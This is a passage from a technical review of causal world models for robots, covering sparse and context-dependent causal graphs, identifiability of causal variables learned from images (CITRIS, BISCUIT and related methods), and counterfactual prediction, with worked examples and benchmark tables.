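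The proof that the meta states are identifiable assumes that a single graph learned from mixed situations contains every arrow found in any of them. A model that lumps locked and unlocked doors together therefore has to include the arrow from push to door for both. Separating the two leaves the locked door with one arrow fewer, so a preference for few arrows favours the right grouping. The list of meta states can be longer than needed. With four entries for two real situations, the model learned near-duplicates and seldom used the odd one out, but with too few entries its performance dropped markedly.

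The researchers tested the method in a version of the chemical environment where the graph switches between a full graph and a sparser one, either a fork or a chain. The table shows prediction accuracy in out-of-distribution states with two noisy objects, along with the standard deviation over eight runs. FCDL is an earlier method that also learns a list of graphs.

| Model | Full or fork | Full or chain |
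|---|---|---|
| Meta-causal graph | 63 ± 14% | 52 ± 7% |
| FCDL | 58 ± 10% | 51 ± 10% |
| CDL (one fixed graph) | 36 ± 2% | 35 ± 2% |
| Dense network | 31 ± 2% | 29 ± 4% |

Letting the graph change made a large difference, although the lead over CDL shrank to about 8 points with six noisy objects. The advantage over FCDL is well within the variation between runs. On a task with a simulated robot arm, the meta-causal agent earned an average reward of 3.19, against 2.77 for FCDL, 2.10 for the dense network and 1.10 for CDL. So a fixed graph can perform worse than no graph, perhaps because a threshold on average dependence drops arrows that matter only in rare states, as with the relay and the lamp.

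Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be unable to reach some states, whatever it does. For example, an agent that never finds the key cannot learn the causal graph that applies when the door is unlocked.

Yang and colleagues' model builds a new graph for every candidate action. For example, pushing a red block into a blue one creates an arrow between the blocks, and grasping the red block may remove it. They have published a plan for testing the model but no results.

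### Better explanations, similar predictions

As the previous section described, when the sparsity penalty was removed from Petri and colleagues' state-space model, its graph connected every pair of objects, but its prediction error rose by only about a fifth. SPARTAN's error also differed little from the ordinary transformer's. It was 7% lower on CREATE, 3% lower on Pong and 2% higher on traffic.

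A graph adds little when predicting familiar scenes, because a dense network with enough data can learn to give irrelevant objects almost no weight. A graph is more useful for explaining a prediction. The dense Pong model can forecast where a paddle will go, but its graph has arrows to the paddle from both the score and the ball, so it does not show that the paddle follows the ball rather than the score.

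Whether the explanation is causal depends on the data. A sparse graph shows which inputs the network needed for its predictions. If the hand and the clock always change together in the log, the network could use the clock instead of the hand. The wording of *SPARTAN* has become more cautious about causality. The 2024 version was subtitled "A Sparse Transformer Learning Local Causation". The NeurIPS version is subtitled "A Sparse Transformer World Model Attending to What Matters", and its abstract describes the model as learning "context-dependent interaction structures", though it still mentions local causal graphs.

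Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*, tested whether sparse graphs can also reveal physical quantities such as mass. Their network compresses a recorded trajectory into a few numbers, from which a second network has to reproduce the motion. The prediction loss doesn't force each number to represent one physical quantity. If quantity p affects only object 1 and q affects only object 2, a network could store (p + q)/2 and (p − q)/2 instead and predict just as well. A preference for few arrows rules out this mixture, because each object would depend on both numbers, which takes four arrows instead of two.

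This argument fails if the true graph is full, as it is for five colliding balls when one fixed graph covers all collisions. It holds again with local graphs. Only the masses of the two colliding balls matter in each collision, so the mass of ball 1 is the only one involved both when it collides with ball 2 and when it collides with ball 3.

The team compared four versions of the second network in four simulated worlds. All four reproduced the motion about equally well. The version with one fixed graph recovered the true quantities in the two worlds where, in theory, a fixed graph is enough, but failed with the colliding balls. Only SPARTAN recovered them reliably in all four worlds. An ordinary transformer also did well with the balls, which the team attributes to attention's tendency to focus on a few inputs. They did not test whether the recovered quantities help an agent plan.

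### One body or many objects

The Control Suite is a hard test for sparsity because five of the eight tasks contain a single linked body and the other three add one object. A kitchen or workshop contains dozens of things that mostly lie still. Scenes with separate objects can have sparse fixed graphs, as in CDL's robot simulation, where about three quarters of the possible arrows were missing.

Many of those arrows were missing, however, because the designers had put things in the scene that the robot could not affect, such as the fixed cube and the drifting markers. Pandaram and colleagues raise this objection to earlier evidence for sparsity. If a robot can pick up any object and put it down against any other, a fixed graph needs an arrow for every ordered pair, which for 20 objects means 380 arrows. In a typical step the robot might move one object and touch a second with it. Adding objects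 therefore strengthens the case for local graphs much more than the case for a fixed one.

Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, tested local graphs in simulated kitchens and households. Their model predicts each object's next state as the sum of its own motion and the effects of the objects currently interacting with it. On Libero, a set of household and table-top tasks, the agent succeeded in 81% of trials with the learned graphs and in 63% with a graph that always connected every object to every other. On new combinations of objects and attributes, it succeeded in 70% of trials with the learned graphs and 52% with the fully connected one.

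Some of this gain may come from the agent's use of the graphs as subgoals, rather than from better prediction. For example, the agent first makes the arm interact with the kettle, then the kettle with the stove. A graph in which everything always interacts provides no such steps. Keeping the learned graphs but removing the part of the policy that chooses subgoals lowered success further, to 58%.

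In a kitchen, the robot's joints still affect one another much as the cheetah's do, so a household model probably needs dense connections within the robot and sparse, changing ones between the robot and the objects around it.

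## Finding causal variables in images

Most of the causal graphs discussed so far connect variables that someone had already named and measured, such as the speed of a block or the angle of a joint. A robot with a camera receives pixels instead. Causal representation learning aims to recover the variables from these raw observations, usually together with the graph that connects them. Training a network to predict images accurately does not achieve this, because many different sets of variables fit the same images equally well.

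### Why accurate prediction is not enough

Picture a camera above two blocks that slide on separate rails. Let x₁ and x₂ be their distances from the middle of the rails, and suppose that the two positions vary independently, each with a Gaussian distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. A network that compresses the images could store x₁ and x₂ in its latent state. It could also store

u = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂

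v = −0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂

which are the same positions measured along rotated axes. When the blocks stand at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the latent state holds u = 2 and v = −1. The decoder, the part of the network that redraws the image, can undo the rotation, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × (−1) = 2 and 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1. It then draws exactly the same picture.

The rotated pair also has the same statistics as the positions. Both u and v have variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and their covariance is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so they are independent standard Gaussians. More images would therefore not favour either description.

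The two descriptions differ when the robot acts. Pushing the first block by one unit raises u by 0.6 and lowers v by 0.8. Raising u by one unit while v stays fixed would require moving the first block by 0.6 and the second by 0.8 together. A causal graph over u and v therefore describes interventions that the robot cannot carry out by pushing a single block. In controlled simulations, such misaligned variables also make planning worse.

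Watching the blocks over time helps only sometimes. If each block follows the rule x′ = 0.9x + noise, with equal noise, then u and v follow the same rule and the ambiguity remains. If the second block's rule is x₂′ = 0.5x₂ + noise, the rotated variables obey

u′ = 0.644u − 0.192v + noise

v′ = −0.192u + 0.756v + noise

This graph has four arrows and the true one has two, so preferring graphs with fewer arrows, which helped Baumgartner and colleagues recover masses, also identifies the real blocks.

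The example depends on the Gaussian distribution only if the decoder is linear. Independent component analysis (ICA), a classical technique for separating mixed signals, recovers independent variables from a linear mixture as long as at most one of them is Gaussian. Neural decoders are nonlinear, so the same problem arises with any continuous distribution. A network can stretch and squeeze each axis until its distribution is Gaussian, rotate the result, and then reverse the stretching. This gives two new independent variables with the original distributions, each of which depends on both blocks.

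Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that nonlinear ICA has no unique solution in general. *CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) cites this result to explain why its method needs extra information. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) concludes that observational data alone is therefore not enough to learn causal variables and their causal model from pixels.

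Even with extra information, most of these methods aim only to identify variables up to order and scale, meaning that each learned variable corresponds to one true variable. A network can't infer from the images which block is "first" or how long a centimetre is.

### Interventions with known targets

In their survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023) sort the methods by the data they require, using the same three layers of seeing, doing and imagining that Bareinboim and colleagues use for causal questions. CITRIS belongs to the layer of doing. It learns from image sequences in which some variables may be intervened on at each step. The training data list which variables were targeted at each step, but not the values they took.

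Suppose a hand sometimes moves the first block, which raises the mean of x₁ from 0 to 5, and the list marks those steps. In the true description, only x₁ changes its behaviour at those steps. In the rotated description, the mean of u rises by 3 and the mean of v falls by 4. CITRIS divides the latent state into groups, assigns each group to one target, and predicts each group from only the previous latent state and its target's mark. If u belongs to the first block and v to the second, the model cannot predict that v falls when the hand moves the first block, so the rotated description fits the data worse.

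The list of interventions has to distinguish the variables from one another. Lippe and colleagues prove that if two variables are only ever intervened on together, or neither is ever intervened on, there are causal systems in which no method can tell them apart. In their example, a ball's horizontal and vertical positions are both Gaussian, and any two perpendicular axes describe its position equally well until an intervention moves the ball along only one axis.

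Interventions also limit which part of a variable a method can find. If the ball moves freely inside one of two boxes, and an intervention transfers it to the other box but keeps its position within the box, the intervention changes only which box the ball is in. CITRIS therefore assigns the box to the intervention target and the position within it to a leftover group. Lippe and colleagues call the part that responds to the intervention the minimal causal variable. A robot that learns this way obtains variables defined by what its own actions change, which is usually the part it needs for control.

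The team tested CITRIS on rendered images of a teapot whose position, rotation, colour and lighting influenced one another over time. The R² score measures how well a learned group predicts a true variable, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). In the better of two CITRIS versions, the groups predicted their matching variables with an average R² of 0.98 and the other variables with at most 0.01 on average. Two earlier methods reached 0.65 and 0.78 on the matching variables. The better version first trains an ordinary autoencoder, which needs no interventions, and then learns an invertible map from its latent state to the causal variables. After training on five object shapes, it still scored 0.94 on two new shapes, although its groups were less cleanly separated.

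CITRIS assumes that causes take at least one time step to act. A camera that records a few frames per second will often capture one block striking another within a single frame, which brings back the ambiguity. A network could store x₁ and the sum x₁ + x₂, with an arrow from x₁ to the sum within the same time step that accounts for every change in the sum when the hand moves the first block. A follow-up, *Causal Representation Learning for Instantaneous and Temporal Effects in Interactive Systems* (2023), proposes resolving this with interventions that cut the target off from its causes within the same step. When a robot grips the second block and places it somewhere, x₂ stops depending on x₁ but the sum still depends on it, so the sum can be ruled out.

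### Pairs of images before and after a change

Brehmer and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that pairs of images taken before and after random, unknown interventions are enough to identify the variables, without a list of targets. In the blocks example, if someone moves the first block by 5 and leaves everything else unchanged, the pair differs by (5, 0) in the true description and by (3, −4) in the rotated one. Pairs collected from many such moves differ along the true axes, which makes it possible to identify the variables.

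This requires the rest of the scene to stay the same, including its random disturbances, so each pair of images is a counterfactual as defined earlier, the same case with one thing changed. Liu, Alahi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Triplet* that such pairs rarely occur naturally and that a robot can produce only some of them. It can keep nearly everything still while it opens a drawer, but it cannot change the weather outside the window, and the camera may move between the two images.

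One benchmark uses 100,000 image pairs from simulated homes and 2,632 pairs from videos of people in kitchens to test whether networks can name the action that connects two images. In the simplest simulated case, with one object in view, an ordinary network was right 96% of the time on familiar combinations of action and object but 36% on new ones. It had learned to recognise the object and guess the action that usually went with it. Adding a penalty that favours few changes in the latent state raised the score on new combinations to 47%, but the standard deviations were 13 and 18 points. Networks did much better with representations already divided into objects or factors, but methods that had to find the division themselves still struggled.

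### BISCUIT and on-or-off interactions

A robot always has a record of its own actions, but it often does not know which variables they affected. Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2023), in *BISCUIT*, show that the action record can be enough to find these variables. They assume that each variable has exactly two mechanisms, one for when the agent interacts with it and one for when it does not. Which mechanism applies depends on the action and the previous state, and the network has to learn this dependence along with the variable. Examples that fit the assumption are a button that the robot presses or leaves alone and a door that it opens or ignores.

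The two blocks show why an on-or-off switch is informative. Suppose the robot can touch nothing, touch the first block or touch the second. Touching a block moves its mean position from 0 to 5.

| Mean of | Touch nothing | Touch block 1 | Touch block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| u | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| v | 0 | −4 | 3 |

Each true variable has two possible means, so one binary switch is enough to describe it, but each rotated variable has three, which is too many for one switch. The network is not told that the second action touched block 1, but only the true variables fit a model with two mechanisms per variable.

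The variables must also have distinct interaction patterns, meaning that no switch is a fixed function of another. The agent therefore must not always affect two variables together, or always affect exactly one of the two. If every touch moved both blocks, x₁ and x₂ would share one pattern and the network could mix them freely. With more than two variables, the proof also requires the effect of an interaction to vary enough, for instance by depending on the previous state differently for each variable. Otherwise the network might account for all the interactions in fewer dimensions than there are variables.

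A few actions can provide the patterns for many variables. With M actions, each variable has one of 2ᴹ possible strings of zeros and ones recording which actions affect it. The all-zero and all-one strings never change, and a string and its opposite count as the same pattern. That leaves 2ᴹ⁻¹ − 1 usable patterns, so n variables need at least floor(log₂ n) + 2 actions (floor means rounding down). Two variables need three actions, as in the table, and 18 variables need six. Earlier methods for similar settings needed at least 2n + 1 different conditions, or 37 for 18 variables. Lippe and colleagues tested the minimum in a synthetic environment, with four sets of interactions for six variables and five for nine, and BISCUIT still recovered the variables. The minimum holds only if an action affects the same variables in every state. If the effect of a touch depends on where the object is, the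 robot may need many more actions, in the worst case a continuous range of them.

The team then tested BISCUIT on CausalWorld, a simulated benchmark in which a three-fingered robot handles objects in an enclosed arena and researchers can directly change properties such as colour and friction. The variables were the state of a cube, the colours of the fingertips, and the friction of the floor, the stage and the cube. BISCUIT's latent variables predicted the matching true variables with an average R² of 0.97 and the others with 0.01. Three rival methods scored between 0.28 and 0.32 on the matching variables, mainly because they failed to reconstruct the robot arms and the cube in the image at all.

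This test was easier than a real workshop in some ways. It showed friction as a colour, whereas friction is normally invisible in a still image. The cube's position, rotation and velocity all change at the same touches, so the team scored them as one variable. Contact was harder because its effect depends on the speed and direction of the fingers, so it is not simply on or off. BISCUIT's learned switch for the cube matched the true collisions with an F1 score of 50%. Collisions happen in only about 5% of frames, and many of the errors came from switching on one frame early.

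The second test used a simulated kitchen from iTHOR, an environment for household agents, with 18 variables such as the position of a plate and whether the microwave is on. The network received each action as the position of a pixel on the object involved, as if a user had clicked on it. BISCUIT scored 0.96 on the matching variables, compared with 0.48 to 0.63 for the other methods. It scored 0.15 on the non-matching variables, where 0 is ideal, because it partly mixed up the egg and the plate. Their positions are strongly correlated because they can never occupy the same place and the agent can hold only one at a time.

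Lippe and colleagues also exchanged single variables between images. They took a picture of a kitchen with a raw egg, replaced its stove and microwave variables with those from another picture, and obtained an image of a raw egg over a burning stove. The simulator never produces this state, because the egg cooks the instant the stove comes on. The result shows that the network represented the egg separately from the stove, a property that a language-model planner later built on. It does not show that the network can predict cooking, because the exchange bypasses the dynamics.

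### Why observation leaves arrows without a direction

Once a method has the variables from successive frames, it can find the causal arrows between them with tests like those of CDL, because causes come before effects. Some systems instead observe a scene only after everything has come to rest, for example a row of fallen dominoes. Without the order of events, they may be able to tell from observation that two variables are linked but not which one causes the other.

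Take three variables with mean 0 and variance 1. In a chain, A → B → C,

B = 0.8A + noise

C = 0.8B + noise

In a fork, A ← B → C,

A = 0.8B + noise

C = 0.8B + noise

The noise has variance 0.36 in every equation. In both worlds, the correlation is 0.8 between A and B, 0.8 between B and C, and 0.64 between A and C. If all the noise is Gaussian, the two worlds have the same joint distribution, and so does the reversed chain, A ← B ← C. In all three, once we know B, knowing A doesn't help predict C.

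Graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class, and independence tests cannot tell them apart, however much data we have. The collider A → B ← C is not equivalent to the other graphs that link A and C through B, because in a collider A and C are independent until we learn the value of B. An observational method can therefore find that A and C are linked through B and that B is not a collider, but it cannot then tell which way either edge points.

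Interventions break the tie. The table gives the expected values of the other two variables after setting B to 2.

| Graph | A after do(B = 2) | C after do(B = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 0 | 1.6 |
| A ← B → C | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| A ← B ← C | 1.6 | 0 |

### *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*

*Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to images. Its system starts with far more information than BISCUIT. The variables are chosen in advance, and every training image is labelled with the value of each one. The agent is also told which variables it may set and which values it may choose. After each intervention, it receives the resulting image and the value that the target variable actually reached. The system is not given the graph or the mechanisms, so it learns causal structure from pixels, but it does not discover the variables.

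Training has several stages:

1. An autoencoder learns to read the labelled variables from the images, and the researchers then freeze it.
2. The agent sets each variable in turn, and the system compares the network's reading of the target with the value the target really reached. It learns a correction from these comparisons and freezes that too.
3. Independence tests on the corrected readings of observational images produce a graph in which some edges have no direction.
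4. The agent repeatedly intervenes on the variable that touches the most undirected edges, and the system uses the responses to direct them.
5. The system fits a linear rule for each variable given its parents.

The second stage is necessary because a reading can follow the right variable on the wrong scale. Suppose that the network reads every tilt of a domino as 0.8 times the true angle. When the agent asks what would happen at a tilt of 20°, the model sets its variable to 20, which in the network's units describes a domino tilted by 25°. The graph may be perfect and the answer still wrong. The correction for each variable has the form

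T(z) = gz + b + Σ wₗ tanh(z − κₗ)

where z is the reading, the κₗ are fixed positions along the scale, and training chooses the other numbers. The slope g must exceed the sum of the absolute values of the weights wₗ. Since tanh never rises more steeply than 1, T then always increases, and the system can invert it when it has to turn a predicted value back into an image.

In a simulated domino scene, the full correction cut the average squared error of the readings from 0.0224 to 0.0129, and a straight-line correction cut it to 0.0147. Correcting the readings also lowered the average error in the predicted effects on other variables, though in only two of three training runs. The curved correction did slightly better than the straight-line one for unusually large interventions and slightly worse for ordinary ones. In a separate test with gears, the readings improved but the predictions got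 slightly worse.

The same domino scene provides the clearest evidence that interventions help. It has seven variables in a chain: a pusher, four dominoes, a bell and a lamp. Equations generate their values and a renderer draws them, so no dominoes physically collide. With 6,000 observational images, the independence tests found all six edges but could not determine the direction of any. The theory predicts this, since any of the seven variables could be the chain's starting point. Ding and colleagues then gave one version of the system 1,800 or 3,600 intervention images and another version the same number of extra observational images. In all three runs, the version with interventions recovered the true graph, while the version with extra observations left all six edges undirected.

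One well-placed intervention can determine the direction of every edge in the chain. If the first domino responds when the agent sets the pusher, the first arrow runs from pusher to domino. The next edge must then point away from the domino, because the opposite arrow would make the domino a collider, which the observations have already excluded. The same reasoning gives the direction of the remaining edges up to the lamp. However, the system sometimes obtains the first arrow by treating the absence of a response as evidence for the opposite direction. When the researchers required evidence from interventions on both ends of an edge, one of the three runs left all six edges undirected.

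Choosing the targets actively saved no data. Setting the variables in a fixed order needed 1,800 images in every run, whereas the active strategy needed 3,600 in two of the three. With newly sampled images, the active strategy failed to finish one run because the response in the wrong direction had a correlation of about 0.153, just above the cut-off of 0.15.

Ding and colleagues also compared complete systems in eight environments. In the SHD scores, a reversed edge counts as one error. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is the average precision as the cut-off for accepting an edge moves from strictest to loosest. ILCM is Brehmer and colleagues' method.

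| Environment | SHD | AUPRC | ILCM's SHD | ILCM's AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino equations | 4 | 0.846 | 6 | 0.194 |
| Domino physics | 0 | 0.982 | 2 | 0.294 |
| Pick and place | 0 | 0.862 | 5 | 0.232 |
| Balance | 6 | 0.413 | 4 | 0.178 |
| Gears | 7 | 0.793 | 5 | 0.177 |
| Spring | 9 | 0.242 | 17 | 0.084 |
| Seesaw | 5 | 0.587 | 8 | 0.231 |
| CausalWorld | 4 | 0.276 | 16 | 0.007 |

The CausalWorld result is weak. An AUPRC of 0.276 means that, averaged over the cut-offs, only about 28% of the accepted arrows were real. The SHD of 4 is hard to interpret, because a graph with no arrows would score the same if the true graph had four, and the paper does not report which CausalWorld task the team used or which variables it scored. The comparison with ILCM is not strong evidence either, because ILCM receives different information and, in a diagnostic run on pick and place, it produced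 nearly the same internal representation for every image. For gears, the paper's appendix describes eight runs with no wrong arrows, which is hard to reconcile with an SHD of 7. The training code and data are private.

### What a real robot could supply

A record of actions is the easiest requirement to meet, because every robot has one. A list of the variables each action affected is harder to get. A robot with touch sensors can detect that it gripped the red block, but not that its elbow also nudged the table. BISCUIT works without this information as long as the nudges do not always accompany the same grip. Distinct patterns of interaction are easy to arrange for separate objects but much harder for properties of one object. A push changes a cube's position and usually its rotation too, so a robot may have to treat them as one variable.

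A robot could also supply some of the verified values that *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* requires. It can place a cup and measure where it ended up, but it cannot directly set friction. A simulator can provide labels for every training image, as can a laboratory with tracking cameras, at some expense.

It is less certain that the interventions are clean. In the physical domino simulation, the agent makes a domino fall by tilting and releasing it, and prevents a fall by fixing it upright. Ding and colleagues concede that confirming the target's final state does not show that the action left every other mechanism unchanged. An arm reaching for one domino might brush another or shake the table, and a graph of four falling events has no variable for such contact or shaking.

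All of these methods also require images that contain enough information to determine the variables, and a single frame often does not. The version of Pong used to test CITRIS encodes the ball's velocity in an additional image channel. A robot could estimate velocity from several frames, but it would have to lift a box to learn the box's mass.

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested how well such methods work on real hardware. They used a closed tunnel containing a coloured lamp, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. The researchers set, and therefore knew, the values of five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. They drew these values from distributions that matched each method's assumptions, so only the real optics might violate those assumptions.

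None of the three methods Gamella and colleagues tried recovered all the inputs. One, which compares images from different interventions, had a mean correlation of 0.89 with the true inputs on simulated images of the tunnel but only 0.29 on real ones, apparently because it assumes images without noise. CITRIS scored an R² of 0.09 on real images and 0.12 on simulated ones, so camera noise cannot be the main reason for its failure. The original experiments used the true variables to choose between trained models, but the researchers left out this step because a real user would not have those variables. They also could not rule out a poor choice of network architecture as a cause. The third method, which combines the images with readings from other sensors, found the colours but not the filter angles, although two of the sensors measured those angles directly. A network with the same architecture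 recovered all five inputs when trained with labels, so the images did contain the missing information.

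## Counterfactual prediction

An agent with the right variables and the right graph can predict what a push will do on average. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened on one past occasion if the push had been different, so the answer depends on the chance disturbances on that occasion. Neither the graph nor any number of experiments is generally enough to determine it.

### Infer the noise, change the action, predict again

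Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, set out the standard procedure, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed:

1. Abduction: infer the noise terms from what happened.
2. Action: replace the mechanism of the action with the alternative value.
3. Prediction: run the model again with the inferred noise.

In the earlier case, the hand moved at speed 2 and the first block at 1.3, so abduction gives a noise of 1.3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.3. The action step sets H = 0, and prediction then gives the block a speed of 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 = 0.3, whereas the average prediction for H = 0 is 0.

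The same procedure works for a chain of causes. If the second block moved at 0.9 one step later, its own noise was 0.9 − 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.12. Had the hand stayed still, the second block would have moved at 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.12 = 0.30, whereas the average prediction is again 0. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that without abduction, the procedure becomes an ordinary prediction of an intervention's effect.

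The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that these three steps define a counterfactual in a structural causal model, and that the answer depends strongly on how the noise enters the equations. It may not be possible to determine this from data.

### Two lamps that no experiment can tell apart

A robot can press a button (A = 1) or leave it alone (A = 0), and a lamp then lights (Y = 1) or stays dark (Y = 0). A hidden fair coin U is tossed each time and comes up 0 or 1. In one world, the button is disconnected and Y = U. In the other, pressing the button reverses the outcome, so Y = U when A = 0 and Y = 1 − U when A = 1.

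| | Y = U | Y = U xor A |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of light after do(A = 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance of light after do(A = 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The lamp lit without a press. Had the robot pressed? | lit | dark |
| The lamp stayed dark without a press. Had the robot pressed? | dark | lit |

The two worlds give the same result in every experiment but opposite answers to every counterfactual question. More presses would not help, since each one comes with a new coin toss. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) traces this obstacle to a 1986 paper by the statistician Paul Holland, which points out that we can observe only one of the possible outcomes in each case. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a version of the example that goes back to Pearl, in which a player bets on a coin and the bet either determines the payout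 or has no effect on it.

*Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) shows why experiments generally can't determine counterfactuals. With a yes-or-no action and a yes-or-no outcome, each occasion belongs to one of four types, in which the outcome is always 0, always 1, the same as the action, or the opposite of the action. The shares of the four types add up to 1, which leaves three unknowns, but experiments measure only two quantities, the rate at which the outcome is 1 under each action.

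In the slippery-floor example, a gentle push moves the box with probability 0.5 and a hard push with probability 0.75 when the robot chooses without regard to the floor. Both pushes could work on anywhere from 25% to 50% of occasions, so the hard push alone could work on 25% to 50%. Gentle pushes fail half the time, so the probability that a hard push would have worked when a gentle one failed is between 0.5 and 1, and even perfect experiments cannot narrow that range.

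More measurement can narrow the range. If the robot also detects that the floor was sticky, where the two pushes work with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5, the same calculation gives a range of 0.44 to 0.56 for the probability that the second push would have worked, given that the first failed.

### Assumptions that settle the answer

An assumption about the mechanism can narrow the possible answers to a single value. If a hard push always works when a gentle one would have, then both would work on every occasion when the gentle one would, which is 50% of occasions. The answer for the box is then exactly 0.5.

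For continuous quantities, the usual assumption is additive noise, as in the block example. The average of B′ at each hand speed then determines the function of H, and the remainder is the noise. Without this assumption, the counterfactual is again undetermined. Suppose the first block's noise is symmetric around zero, and a second model flips the sign of the disturbance whenever the hand is still. Both models give the same distribution of block speeds for every hand speed, but the second predicts that the block would have moved at −0.3 instead of 0.3. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) uses the same construction, pairing Y = U with a model that flips the sign of U when X is negative.

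Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove a more general condition for a single outcome variable. The noise must be independent of the variable's parents, and increasing the noise must move the outcome in the same direction for all values of the parents. Being able to compute the noise from the outcome and the parents is not enough, since U can be computed from Y and A in both lamp worlds. If a confounder makes the noise depend on the parents, their other theorems recover the answer under further conditions, using either an adjustment variable or an instrument, which is a variable that affects the outcome only through the parents.

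Each case is assumed to keep its rank when the action changes. If a block moved faster than 62% of blocks pushed at speed 2, it would also have moved faster than 62% of blocks left alone had it not been pushed. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) compares this with an assumption in epidemiology that rules out "defiers", people who would be protected by exposure to a risk factor.

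A gust of wind that adds to a block's speed fits the condition well, but contact often doesn't. Suppose a robot can aim a peg slightly left or right of a hole, and its arm drifts to the right. The same drift would help if the robot had aimed left and hurt if it had aimed right, as in the xor lamp. Ranks also make no sense for a position and an angle taken together, and Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues say it is unclear how to extend the condition to outcomes with several dimensions.

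A learned dynamics model can follow the three steps of counterfactual inference without a graph. Its user could treat the difference between the predicted and actual next latent state as the noise and add it to the prediction for another action. This assumes that the noise is additive in the latent state, but noise that is additive in the world may not be additive there if the network stretches physical quantities unevenly.

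### When a planner needs a counterfactual

A robot choosing its next push does not know the coming disturbance, so the question it faces is interventional, as Madapathi notes. In the lamp example, a planner trying to turn on the light gains nothing from knowing which world it is in, because pressing and not pressing work equally often in both. Researchers use the term "counterfactual" loosely. In *Do-JEPA*, a method for training world models, Resani and Shi (2026) describe comparing one possible action with another as a counterfactual question.

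Information about a past attempt helps the robot choose its next command when the same disturbance will affect the next attempt. Suppose the robot wants the first block to move at 1, sets the hand to 2 and gets 1.3. If a brief jolt added the extra 0.3, the best command for the next attempt is still 2. If the table slopes and will keep adding 0.3, the best command is (1 − 0.3)/0.5 = 1.4, which is also the command the robot should have given the first time.

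*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) tests counterfactual prediction in simulation through a task it calls hindsight planning. The planner is given the outcome of an event, such as where a boat ended up in an unseen current, and picks the command it predicts would have reached a goal in that same event. The researchers then replay the event with the new command. The counterfactual model succeeded in 35–69% of events, compared with 9–25% for an ordinary predictor built on the same frozen networks. A planner with access to the simulator and the full starting state, but not the outcome, succeeded in 14–23%, so the advantage came from what the outcome revealed about the disturbance. After two further attempts at the same event, the counterfactual model reached 51–97%, while the ordinary predictor remained at 9–24%.

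The replay repeats the original disturbance exactly, and the setup guaranteed that every goal was reachable. A real second attempt benefits only to the extent that the current is still flowing.

### Hiding objects during training

In *Causal-JEPA*, Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) try to improve counterfactual reasoning by changing what a network sees during training. A frozen encoder divides each video frame into slots. Training hides the slots of randomly chosen objects throughout the recent past, except in the earliest frame, which identifies the hidden objects. The network has to predict both the hidden states and the future. It cannot extend an object's own motion when that motion is hidden, so it has to use the other objects.

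The main test is CLEVRER, a benchmark of synthetic videos of colliding objects, with questions about what happened, why, what will happen next, and what would have happened without a certain object. Nam and colleagues use the trained model to extend each video from 128 to 160 frames, then train a separate network, ALOE, to answer the questions from the resulting slots. The table gives the share of counterfactual questions answered correctly with two slot encoders.

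| Objects hidden in training | VideoSAUR encoder | SAVi encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7% | 41.1% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 43.1% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 60.2% |
| 3 | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 68.8% | 34.1% |

The rise from 47.7% to 68.8% is large, and accuracy on the other kinds of question also rose by 3 to 12 points with this encoder. With SAVi, hiding four objects reduced performance overall, so the best number to hide depends on the encoder.

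It is less clear that the benefit comes from hiding whole objects. Nam and colleagues also hid the same amount of information in scattered pieces, which gave 68.9% on CLEVRER's counterfactual questions, and in continuous stretches, which gave 69.8%. Both worked about as well as hiding whole objects.

The score also does not show that the model can simulate a world with an object removed. The model only predicts how the original video continues, and ALOE learns to answer the counterfactual questions from examples with known answers. The better slots evidently make this easier to learn. CLEVRER also contains no actions, so it cannot test whether a model can predict what would have happened if a robot had acted differently.

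Planning on PushT gives more direct evidence about control. DINO-WM represents each frame by 196 image patches of 384 numbers each, while Causal-JEPA uses six vectors of 128 numbers (four slots, the action, and the agent's own position and velocity), or about 1% as many numbers. With the same CEM planner, DINO-WM succeeded in 91.3% of trials and Causal-JEPA in 88.7%. Planning for 50 trials took 673 seconds with Causal-JEPA and 5,763 with DINO-WM. Without object masking, the same slot model succeeded in 76.0% of trials. The form of masking did matter here. Hiding continuous stretches instead of whole objects cut success to 55.3%, and hiding twice as much in that way cut it to 5.3%.

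Nam and colleagues say that they do not identify causes. By "causal" they mean dependence of the future on the past that stays stable when objects are hidden. An earlier version of the paper called its method "latent interventions", and the conference version changed this to "latent masking". The new term is more accurate because filling in hidden objects does not correspond to any intervention. If one block pushes another and the first block is hidden, the second block's speed a moment later is excellent evidence about the first. A network that fills gaps this way learns to infer causes from effects as readily as effects from causes, which is useful for perception.

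### Replaying one saved state

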